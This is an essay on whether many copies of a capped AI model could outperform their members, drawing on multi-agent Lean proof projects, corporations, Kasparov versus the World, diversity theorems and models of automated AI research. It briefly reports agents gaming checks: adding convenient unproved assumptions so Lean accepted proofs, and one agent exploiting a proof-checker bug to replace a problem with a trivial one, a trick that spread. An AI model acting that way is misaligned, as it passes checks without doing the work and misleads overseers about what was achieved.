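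The Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart describes the work in detail in *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026). Axiom began with a plan of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, and the next day the first agents started claiming tasks from a shared list. Some agents split theorems into parts, some searched for existing results, and others wrote proofs, reviewed statements or merged code. An agent that needed an unproved result could pass the job of proving it to another agent. Mathematicians dealt with the main obstacles, and engineers kept the system running. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), credits 31 people.

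The first serious problem was that agents proved the wrong statements. If a task was hard, an agent might add a convenient assumption and prove the theorem from that. Lean accepted the proof because the conclusion followed from the assumption, but nobody had proved the assumption. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines of code that relied on such unproved assumptions. As with the faulty software tests discussed earlier, more attempts would not have helped, because a proof could pass the check without establishing the intended theorem.

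Then the checking became too slow. Changing a basic theorem could force Lean to recheck everything that relied on it, so the engineers let agents share results that Lean had already confirmed and ran checks in parallel.

On 13 October the project almost stopped making progress. The agents produced code all day but completed only one of the project's intermediate goals. The remaining problems each contained many smaller unsolved ones, and the agents couldn't tell which of their proofs brought them closer to finishing. People, rather than the agents, noticed this lack of progress and changed the plan. Axiom divided the work into smaller, clearer tasks and required agents to explain how the small proofs would combine into the result they needed. It announced the finished proof less than two weeks later, but the new plan may not be the only reason, because Axiom also kept adjusting its mix of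 models during the project.

The published proof also contained errors. Axiom lists 34 noteworthy places where it had to depart from the literature. In the most serious case, agents found a counterexample to a step in a 1986 argument by John Walter. The theorem Walter was trying to prove was still true, but it needed a different proof. Axiom consulted two experts, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and the key idea came from a theory Solomon had proposed in 1976. The agents then formulated and proved a new theorem to make the proof work. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter proof that didn't need the new theorem.

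An earlier project at Tsinghua University indicates how much of this work can be done in parallel. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the Tsinghua team formalised four theorems from the same classification. Agents worked on independent tasks in parallel but made changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. This was 4.2 times as fast as doing everything in sequence. The project contained 30,298 statements, and the longest chain of dependent statements was 458 layers deep. If every statement took equally long, even unlimited agents could have worked only about 66 times as fast as one.

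### Could weaker models have done it?

Each of these projects had an exact goal before work began, whether it was a theorem or an 835-page manual. People knew the goal was achievable because somebody had already achieved it. The agents could check much of their work automatically. Lean checked every proof, and compiler errors showed Cursor's agents when their pieces no longer fitted together, although the agents never saw the tests that graded them. All the agents could look up the state of the project, so none of them had to hold it in its own context.

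A clear chain of command seems to help as well. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with well-defined requests and results, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived equals with their own goals.

Organisation matters a great deal under these conditions. Agents that had been failing to prove Fermat's Last Theorem succeeded once they had a better system for sharing work, and the same Grok model built a working database after an earlier, chaotic attempt. If models had stopped improving in mid-2026, companies could still have got much more out of them by organising them better.

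It is harder to say how weak the models can be before this stops working. In principle, a formal proof can be broken into steps so small that a very weak model could check or even supply each one, but someone has to find those steps. In the Fermat project, one accepted proof ran to 7,300 lines and passed on the first attempt. A weaker model would have needed that theorem split into smaller pieces, which would have shifted the difficulty from the agents that write proofs to the agents that divide the work.

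Neither Anthropic nor Axiom has reported giving the whole job to a much weaker model. Cursor's results suggest that a company could use cheap models for most roles as long as strong models did the planning, and Cursor's bills suggest that the savings would be large. A limit on the best available planner would still restrict which projects the company could divide into work that cheap models can do.

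## Whether a group can find what none of its members could

The projects in the last section all aimed for results that people had already achieved. A company with a million researcher-level instances will also want results that nobody has achieved, and some of those may require an idea that no researcher at that level would have. If an idea only makes sense as a whole, one mind has to hold all of it, and adding minds that can each hold only a part may not help. On this view, a group could become very good at everything else and still never have the ideas that Bostrom's quality superintelligence could have.

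None of the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem needed to understand the whole proof, because Wiles had already understood it and written it down. A group looking for a new proof can't divide the work this way, because there is no proof yet to split into parts.

### Corporations as superintelligences

Corporations are the closest thing we have to a superintelligence made of ordinary members, so both sides cite them as evidence. Genewein and colleagues imagine fully automated corporations that solve problems none of their members could, much as a research institute can do work that no single polymath could. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* answers that they are, but only in a limited sense that falls short of Bostrom's collective superintelligence.

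Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, explains the limits in more detail in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?* SpaceX can design a better rocket than any engineer could alone, because one employee knows engines, another knows aerodynamics and a third knows avionics. This makes the company's ability broader than a person's, but not higher. Some work doesn't divide this way. A company that had to win a strategy game would hire the best player it could find, because several fairly good players sharing one army would lose to one excellent player. Miles suspects that business strategy is similar, and that companies usually outwit their competitors because a few decision-makers are unusually clever.

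A group can also ask every member for an idea and use the best one. Miles simulated this with ideas whose quality varies around an average of 100. The best of two ideas averaged about 107, the best of 100 about 125, and the best of 1,000 about 135. He gives the standard deviation as 20, but his results fit a value of about 10, at which the best of a million ideas would average only about 149. The team of a thousand is clearly superhuman, since one person would hardly ever match even the worst of the ideas it chooses, but each of those ideas is one that a single person could have had.

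Miles admits that this model overestimates corporations, because it treats people's ideas as independent. It overestimates groups of copies of one AI model even more. If half the variance in the quality of their ideas is shared, the best idea from a million copies scores about 134 on average, no better than the best from 2,000 independent thinkers.

Someone in the group also has to recognise the best idea. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake. The move, now known as Move 37, turned out to be decisive. Miles argues that a corporation of human Go players would never have made this move, because even if one player had suggested it, the others would have rejected it. On this account, a group's creativity is limited by its decision-makers' ability to recognise good ideas.

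An AI organisation can partly escape this limit when it can test an idea. Two instances can play a Go position to the end thousands of times and count the wins. Launching a rocket is also a conclusive test, but it may destroy the rocket. Miles points out that telling from the blueprints whether a rocket will explode takes much the same skill as designing one that won't. The members' poor judgement therefore matters least where tests use few resources.

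### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against anybody who wanted to take part. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries joined the World Team, which always played the move with the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves, played over four months at roughly a move a day. Miles counts the game as evidence that teams cannot pool their intelligence well enough to beat a much better player.

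The physicist Michael Nielsen draws almost the opposite conclusion in *Kasparov versus the World*. The World lost, but it played far better than its members could have been expected to play alone, and Kasparov admitted that he often couldn't tell who was winning. Voting by itself doesn't explain this. The former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a World Team in an earlier game, and in Kasparov's game 2.4% of the votes on one move were for illegal moves.

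Nielsen credits better organisation. Microsoft, which sponsored the game, set up a discussion forum and appointed four strong teenage players to recommend moves. One of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, kept a public tree of moves and replies, where she collected the best analysis from the forum and several grandmasters. This saved people from analysing lines that others had already refuted. On the tenth turn she proposed a move that nobody had played in a recorded game, and Kasparov called it a great move. From then until the 50th move, the World always followed her recommendation, even when the other three advisers agreed on a different move.

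Readers of Nielsen's essay dispute how much the crowd contributed. One experienced player argues that Kasparov faced Krush and a few grandmasters, while thousands of people voted as they were told. He says he would have bet on three weaker grandmasters against Kasparov at this slow pace. Krush said she used ideas from many people, and Nielsen agrees that some contributed far more than others. On either account, weaker players working together came close to drawing against a much stronger one.

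The World could have drawn the game. Computer analysis that became possible only later shows that its first losing mistake in the endgame came on move 54, when it followed Krush's suggestion. Each of the other three advisers had suggested a move that would have kept the draw.

Kasparov is partly the wrong comparison for the company with a million instances, because he wasn't a member of the World Team. If single models have stopped improving, there may be no stronger model to lose to, so the relevant question is whether the group plays better than its best member. The World Team probably did. But nobody had Krush play Kasparov alone with a day for each move, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the group rather than the extra time.

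Chess also suits a group unusually well. It is so varied that many players knew some small area as well as Kasparov did, and strong players can usually agree on whether a line of play works. Nielsen later made such agreement a condition. According to Physics Today's review of his book *Reinventing Discovery*, he expects online groups to scale up their intelligence in fields with a "shared praxis", roughly a set of shared methods for judging contributions.

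### Past leaps in intelligence

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that intelligence has always been social, and that each earlier leap came from a new kind of group and not from better brains. In their account, primates became more intelligent as their social groups grew. Language let each generation build on the knowledge of the last, an effect the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions work over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the whole economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than the scribe.

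History is the best evidence that a limit on individuals need not limit the group. Human brains have changed little in ten thousand years, yet people can do far more together than they could then. But accumulated knowledge has also made individuals more capable. A student who learns calculus today can solve problems that Archimedes could not. A model with fixed weights doesn't learn lastingly as the student does, so its instances depend on written notes.

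Evans and colleagues also find a kind of social reasoning inside single models. When DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B work on hard problems, they write out arguments between several points of view, and encouraging this made them more accurate. Nobody had trained them to do this, but it became more common when developers rewarded correct answers. This is good evidence that debate helps, but it weakens the case for organisations, since one instance can apparently hold the debate by itself.

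The network scientist Petter Holme replied to the essay in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He points out that groups can be stupid as well as clever, and that academic science gets diminishing returns on investment. He raises the possibility that collective intelligence brought humanity to its present knowledge, which AI models then absorbed, but that collective stupidity now cancels out that intelligence, so neither people nor agents will get much further. He thinks nobody knows yet whether this is so, and that people should stop basing predictions about AI agents on analogies with human society.

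Experiments with agents show both tendencies. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference in which agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

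### Diverse groups and the Hong–Page theorem

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) expect the deepest discoveries to come from groups of AI agents that think differently from each other. Such groups search more widely and are slower to settle on a wrong answer. For example, most doctors once blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. But a few researchers kept pursuing the bacterial theory, and in the 1980s it turned out to be right. A diverse group can also let some members take risks while others stay close to the evidence, whereas a single researcher would find it hard to do both.

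They rely partly on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In Hong and Page's model, every possible solution to a problem has a value, and exactly one solution is the best. An agent starts from some solution and improves it until it gets stuck. The next agent continues from there, and the group stops when no member can improve the result. The theorem has three main conditions:

- No agent can reach the best solution from every starting point.
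- For every solution except the best, some type of agent in the pool can improve on it.
- One type of agent performs better on average than all the others.

If the pool is large enough, a big enough team chosen at random will then beat a team of the same size made up of the best individuals.

Suppose solutions have values from 1 to 4. Agent P can get from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, but gets stuck at 2. Agent Q can only get from 2 to 3. Starting from 1, P stops at 2 and Q stays at 1, but together they reach 4. A thousand copies of P still stop at 2. The theorem works in the same way, because in a very large pool the best individuals are all of the same type, so a team of them gets stuck wherever one of them would. Few employers could hire a team of identical top performers, but an AI company gets one by default when it runs copies of one model, so the theorem fits AI better than it fits most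 human teams.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem is nearly trivial, because its conclusion follows almost immediately from its assumptions. She also objected that Hong and Page's simulations show the benefits of randomness, not diversity, which Singer disputed in 2019. For an AI organisation, the most important condition is the second, that some agent in the pool can always take the next step. A group can then reach a solution that no member could reach alone, but only because the members already have all the necessary steps between them. The agents must also agree on which of two solutions is better, so the model includes a perfect verifier.

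It is doubtful that real models meet the second condition. The evidence on shared errors suggests that when one model gets stuck, models from other companies often get stuck in the same place. Singer and Garzino Demo suggest three ways to make agents more diverse: more randomness in their answers, different personas, and different training data or designs. They acknowledge that a model asked to criticise itself will still have the same gaps, but this is also true of a model given a new persona. A model that has never learned about a certain chemical reaction won't know about it when it plays an economist or a political theorist. Only different training can add knowledge or methods that the first model lacks.

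Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that instances of a model would have similar biases even if each were as clever as Einstein, and that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell expects AI teams to become more diverse, because developers can reshape a neural network much more easily than anyone can reshape a brain. With enough investment, AI teams could eventually become more diverse than human ones.

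### The abstraction barrier

There may be steps that no present model can take, however diverse the pool. Models learn mostly from human writing, so they learn about the world through concepts that people already have. This may prevent them from forming fundamentally new concepts, a possibility that Genewein and colleagues call the *abstraction barrier*.

The idea comes from one of their co-authors, Alexander Lerchner, whose own paper, *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), is about consciousness. Lerchner argues that symbols exist only once a being with experiences has divided the continuous physical world into a limited set of meaningful states. If he is right, a computer can rearrange the symbols people give it but can't discover new basic ones. Many philosophers would reject this premise, but the barrier could exist without it, because current training methods reward models for absorbing human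 concepts.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment. Suppose developers trained a modern model on the usual amount of text, but with no science from Newton onwards. They think it highly improbable that the model could reach general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Similarly, today's rapidly rising test scores could mean that models are mastering what humans know without being about to go beyond it.

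But Newton, too, had only pre-Newtonian books. He could also observe the world, do experiments and build on Kepler's laws, which Kepler had worked out from tables of planetary positions. No one person went from Newton's starting point to general relativity either. That took more than two centuries and many people, each of whom learned what others had found before. The fair comparison is between human society and a society of such models, with laboratories and plenty of time. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a test that starts later, in which an AI would have to come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. In 2025 he said AI clearly could not do this yet.

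### Where a new concept could come from

Genewein and colleagues suggest that a collective could become superintelligent even if the barrier keeps every single model near human level. This could mean that the collective outperforms experts without forming new concepts, because most tasks don't require them. That is plausible for most tasks, but their definition of superintelligence covers virtually all tasks, and tens of thousands of experts do sometimes form new concepts in ten years. It could also mean that the collective forms concepts that none of its members could. They don't explain how it would do this, and they add that overcoming the barrier directly may require models that learn by interacting with the world.

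No step in the organisation's work seems to supply the concept. Extra copies don't help if each has no chance of thinking of it. A planner can't assign a part of the task that it can't describe. Voters and reviewers only choose among ideas that somebody has already had. If no member can form the concept at all, or understand it in pieces, the group can't form it either.

But a concept that can't be reached in one step may be reachable in many. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) objects that ideas must exist before they can be combined, and that open-ended intelligence must also invent new *primitives*, basic units that make later observations simpler to describe. The objection is weaker in mathematics, where every new concept is defined in terms of older ones, so a model that knows the older ones could in principle write down the definition. The difficulty is telling which of the countless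 possible definitions are worth having, which no proof checker can do. An organisation could give a new definition to a thousand agents and see whether their proofs get shorter, but this test would be slow and expensive.

Specialists could each contribute a different part of a discovery. Einstein needed the geometry of curved spaces for general relativity, and his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, helped him find it. But Genewein and colleagues write that specialisation among AI agents has often been superficial so far, because the specialists are usually the same general model given different instructions. Groups of agents therefore gain mostly from working in parallel.

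Accumulated written knowledge looks more promising. One instance notices a pattern and names it, another uses the name in a proof, and a third builds on the result. After enough rounds, the shared library may contain ideas that no instance could have reached from the starting point. The 29,500 intermediate theorems of the Fermat project are a library of this kind, although they follow a proof that people had already found. The limit on a single model then applies to the size of each step. It would stop the group only when the next step is too large for any instance, or when understanding the latest ideas takes more background than an instance can read and use at once.

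In the natural sciences, a new concept also has to fit the physical world. The agents can't be sure of that from a library alone, so they would still have to wait for experiments.

### The proofs of late 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, had no known proof to follow, unlike Fermat's Last Theorem. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community has verified it, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

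Two weeks later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes six papers that construct "exotic" spheres, spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Lean has checked the main result.

These results make it hard to maintain that AI can only repeat what people have already thought. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that AI's earlier successes might have been on famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result to watch for, and a week before the announcement forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. The mathematician Kit Yates suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that the proof may be mathematics'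 equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37.

It is less clear whether either result needed a new *concept*. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing set of rules, and creating a new way of thinking. Genewein and colleagues place AI's achievements, including its proofs of new theorems, mostly in the first two kinds. The new results could belong there too. People had stated both problems precisely, and a computer could check the answers. A surprising proof can still use only known concepts, and mathematicians have known of exotic spheres in seven dimensions since 1956.

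TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes the original Riemann proof as unreadable to humans, which makes it hard to search for new ideas. A 76,000-line version, less than a hundredth as long, appeared five days later, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If the proof contains a new concept, mathematicians now have a better chance of finding it.

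Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test. A group limited to problems with such tests could still achieve an enormous amount, but it might be no better than its members at judging a new theory whose value takes decades to become clear.

The proofs are weaker evidence about groups. We can't tell from the name "Claude" whether one instance found the decisive step or thousands found it together. The 17 million lines don't settle this, since many agents can write them out in parallel once somebody knows how the argument goes. A human, Alpöge, also guided the approach to the Riemann proof until, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Single models were improving quickly at the time, so a better model could explain both results without better organisation.

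To separate these explanations, somebody would have to run an experiment roughly like Cursor's with SQLite on an unsolved problem, keeping the model the same while changing the organisation. One instance would get as many tokens as a whole group, the same tools, and as much time as it could use. If it stopped making progress and the group went on to solve the problem, the group would have found something its members could not find alone.

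## When AI researchers multiply without getting smarter

A company with a million researcher-level instances could assign them to AI research. If they find a way to run their model with half the compute, the company can run two million of them on the same chips, and the larger workforce can look for further efficiency gains. Most arguments for runaway self-improvement rely on a feedback loop like this, which can operate even if no model gets smarter. Part of this loop already exists, since AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they are on track to do most AI research and development within a few years.

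Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly new savings get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes two papers. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down.

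But suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. The two researchers write them in a month and a half, and if the pattern continues, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. The toy model then reaches an infinite number of researchers after eight months. The workforce doubles whenever efficiency does, so the loop speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

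### The standard growth model

Economists describe the same contest with a formula that goes back to Charles Jones's work in 1995. If A is the efficiency of the software and N is the number of researchers,

growth rate of A = δ × N^λ × A^(−β)

The constant δ reflects how productive each researcher is. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. The exponent λ measures the gain from adding researchers who work in parallel, and it is usually below 1. It is like the exponent Ord estimated for swarms of agents.

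When people do the research, N doesn't depend on A. When AI does it on a fixed stock of chips, N is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers. Replacing N with A gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

The growth rate therefore rises as A rises only if λ is greater than β, that is, only if the *returns to research*, r = λ/β, are greater than 1.

Suppose β is 0.5. If λ is 0.6, then r is 1.2, and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 7% (a factor of 2^0.1). If λ is 0.4, then r is 0.8, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 7% (a factor of 2^(−0.1)).

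The value of r determines whether growth speeds up, but not how sharply. With λ = 0.06 and β = 0.05, r is still 1.2, but the growth rate rises by only 0.7% per doubling. The model also assumes that λ stays the same however large the workforce becomes, an assumption Trammell disputes.

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work. For A to grow at a steady rate, N^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so over a long period r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles.

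### If models can only get cheaper

All the researchers in this model are equally capable, and A only determines how many there are. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) therefore calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. The paper treats it as a lower bound on what could happen, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

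A limit on individual models removes that second option. The company's model stays at the level of a good researcher, and A can rise only if running a model at that level becomes cheaper. The loop can still continue, because in the standard model it doesn't depend on researchers getting smarter.

This can't continue forever, because running a model of a given ability must take some minimum amount of compute. Nobody knows how far away that minimum is. Eth and Davidson expect plenty of room for improvement, partly because the first AI that can automate AI research will probably take orders of magnitude more computation to train than a human brain uses before adulthood. That comparison is a reason to expect training to need less compute, but it doesn't show how much less compute a trained model could need to run.

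Eth and Davidson suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling takes a month. On that assumption, the two cases worked out above would reach the floor after the following times:

| How much cheaper the model can get | r = 1.2 (λ = 0.6) | r = 0.8 (λ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 7.5 months | 14 months |
| 1 million times | 11 months | 3.5 years |
| 1 billion times | 13 months | 8 years |

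If the compute needed to run the model can fall only a thousandfold, the company's million researchers become a billion within 14 months, whether the loop speeds up or slows down. The value of r matters much more if the compute can fall much further. The real times would be longer, because reductions would presumably get harder to find as the software neared its limit, where Eth and Davidson note that r must fall to zero.

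The calculation also treats improvement as continuous, but a company has to produce each cheaper version of its model before benefiting from it. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the *generation time*. He shows that, however large the gain from each trip, A can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the generation time stops falling and each trip improves A by the same proportion, A grows exponentially from then on.

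A limit on single models could shorten the generation time. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, training becomes 30 times as efficient, and a company uses the gain to train a model ten times larger in a third of the time. If larger models were no better, the company could use the whole gain for speed and cut a two-month training run to two days. Ord still thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero, because each kind of improvement probably needs some minimum amount of time.

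Even a company that reached the efficiency floor quickly would only have more of the same AI researchers. Ord points out that today's kinds of model might still fail at tasks with no clean way to rate the results, even with unlimited effective compute. Once the software reached the floor, the workforce could grow only as fast as the hardware. With a constant budget and chips that give 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar each year, the workforce would take about 20 months to double.

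### What the estimates of r measure

Ideas can get much harder to find without r falling below 1. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared research effort with results across the US economy. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had four decades earlier, in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled about four times over that period, while chip density doubled about 20 times. Each doubling of effort came with roughly five doublings of density, so r was about 5.

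The value of r for the whole economy is very different. Bloom and colleagues estimated that US research effort must double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. At 2% a year, income doubles every 35 years, so r is about 0.4. The question is therefore whether r for AI software is closer to the value for chips or the value for the whole economy.

Eth and Davidson use the same kind of comparison for software. Most of their figures come from Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with growth in research effort. For image recognition, it used the number of researchers in the field as a proxy for research effort.

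| Field | Central estimate of r | What became more efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Training |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Use of training data |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Mostly running |
| Solving logic problems (satisfiability) | 3.5 | Running |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Running |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Running |

Eth and Davidson consider the image recognition estimate the most relevant of Epoch AI's five, but its range is 0.8 to 2.4, so the true value could be above or below 1. They make the last estimate themselves and trust it least. At the median, algorithms for large problems improved by 28% a year, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, and dividing the first rate by the second gives 4.

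If a company's models can't get smarter, it can add AI researchers only by reducing the compute needed to run each one. The image recognition figure doesn't measure that kind of saving. The estimates for chess, logic problems and linear programming mostly do, but those programs have little in common with a language model.

Training and running costs have tended to fall at similar rates. In image recognition, the compute needed to train a model to a given standard halved about every 16 months, and the compute needed to run one halved about every 15. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut running costs for language models with published weights about threefold a year, which is the low end of their three- to sixfold range for training. So r for running costs might be close to r for training or somewhat lower, but neither comparison measures it directly.

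Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate of r. Better scaffolding and faster text generation add to the gains from training, and might increase r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities might double it again. Their best guess is then 1 to 4, which they lower to 0.5 to 2 because a fixed stock of chips limits experiments.

The allowance for new capabilities doesn't apply in the capped case. Halving the final range to remove it would leave r between 0.25 and 1. This is a rough estimate, since Eth and Davidson don't say exactly how much of their range depends on the allowance. But it suggests that a loop which only makes models cheaper is more likely to slow down than to speed up. The loop could still multiply the workforce enormously before it stopped, as the earlier table shows.

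### Researchers also need experiments

The standard model multiplies researchers but leaves out the chips they need for experiments. If testing each new idea requires a large training run, a billion researchers with the same computing power as before may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

How much this matters depends on how well one input can replace the other, which economists call the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips, for example by designing better experiments. If σ is below 1, each input becomes much less useful when the other is scarce. A common formula combines N researchers and an amount K of research compute like this:

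research input = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)N^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ reflects how much compute matters. Suppose γ and σ are both 0.5, and K and N both start at 1, so the research input is also 1. Multiplying the number of researchers by a million raises the research input to just under 2, and no number of researchers can raise it above 2.

The ceiling rises quickly as σ approaches 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, but that other parts of the economy often have values below 1. For example, a 2014 study by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval put σ at about 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. The ceiling is about five times the original research input at that value, and 32 times at σ = 0.83.

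These ceilings depend on how scarce researchers are at the start. If the company has plenty of compute but too few people to use it well, so that γ is only 0.1, the ceiling for σ = 0.5 rises from twice the original input to ten times.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when growth would accelerate if the amount of research compute stayed fixed. In the notation used here, their conditions are:

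| Elasticity of substitution | Growth accelerates if |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r is greater than 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | r × (1 − γ) is greater than 1 |
| σ below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, because it would allow growth to explode even with a constant number of human researchers. The middle condition is also demanding. When σ is 1, γ equals compute's share of research spending. Whitfill cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Those figures put labour's share at about 41%, so r would have to exceed 2.4.

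*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes a similar calculation with a labour share of one-third. At a leading company, research compute grew at a rate of about 1.3, the number of researchers at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the weighted growth in compute and researchers gives an r of about 0.96. If only the number of researchers can grow, r falls by two-thirds, to about 0.3.

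### Two estimates of σ that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries in this period. If companies can easily replace researchers with computing power, they should have responded by using far more of it per researcher.

When the price of compute fell 1% relative to wages, compute per researcher rose by about 2.6%, so the first estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value, a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

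But researchers may need experiments close in size to the best current models, rather than just more compute. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which the input is the number of these experiments a company can run. The price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that researchers can't do without these experiments. The second estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they get more experiments.

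The two estimates use the same history but differ in what they assume a researcher needs from a chip. One piece of evidence favours the second estimate. If raw compute were the right input, adjusting for the size of a company's training runs should not change the result, but doing so changes it completely.

The data are better suited to the first estimate. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption in effect fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, whose effect the second estimate is supposed to measure. They acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

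The first estimate isn't secure either. It stays above 1 when Whitfill and Wu use only DeepMind's data or leave out 2024, but it falls to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. The choice of price data could therefore change the answer, although 0.89 is only about one standard error below 1, which is too close to show that chips and researchers are complements. Whitfill and Wu leave the question open. Whitfill adds that σ could fall as the number of researchers grows, in which case an explosion might start but not last.

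### Getting more from the same chips

Eth and Davidson respond to the compute objection by arguing that AI researchers would have strong reasons to use less compute, and many ways to do it. These researchers could find bugs before starting an experiment, stop it once the result was clear, and analyse each result in much more depth. They could also work on prompting and scaffolding, which need little compute to test. Small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute.

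These replies show that companies could save compute, but not that the savings would keep pace with a workforce that keeps doubling. Some past progress may also have depended on growing hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few innovations that help more at larger scales. A company with a fixed amount of compute would get less from such innovations. But the essay also suggests that most software progress may come from better data, which a large workforce could continue to produce.

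There is a stronger reply if models have reached a limit. In Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, better algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because companies use the gain to train more powerful frontier models, and the experiments have to grow with them. If the frontier stops moving, the experiments can stay the same size, so an algorithm that cuts the compute needed for training to a third lets a company run three times as many full-scale experiments on the same chips.

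More efficient training therefore matters after all, because it allows more experiments, just as running models more efficiently allows more AI researchers. If both efficiencies double, the research input doubles too, whatever the value of σ, and growth again accelerates if r is greater than 1. This wouldn't help with experiments that can't be made to use less compute, such as those that test a much larger model in the hope of getting past the limit. But if the frontier has stalled, much of the compute objection no longer applies to the narrower task of making the present model more efficient.

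### Loops through chips and money

A real company would not keep its hardware fixed, and its AI researchers could also help improve and produce chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers three feedback loops separately, and estimates the chance that each could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. In principle, none of these loops requires smarter models, but the models must be capable enough to do the work, and they might not be if they stopped improving too early.

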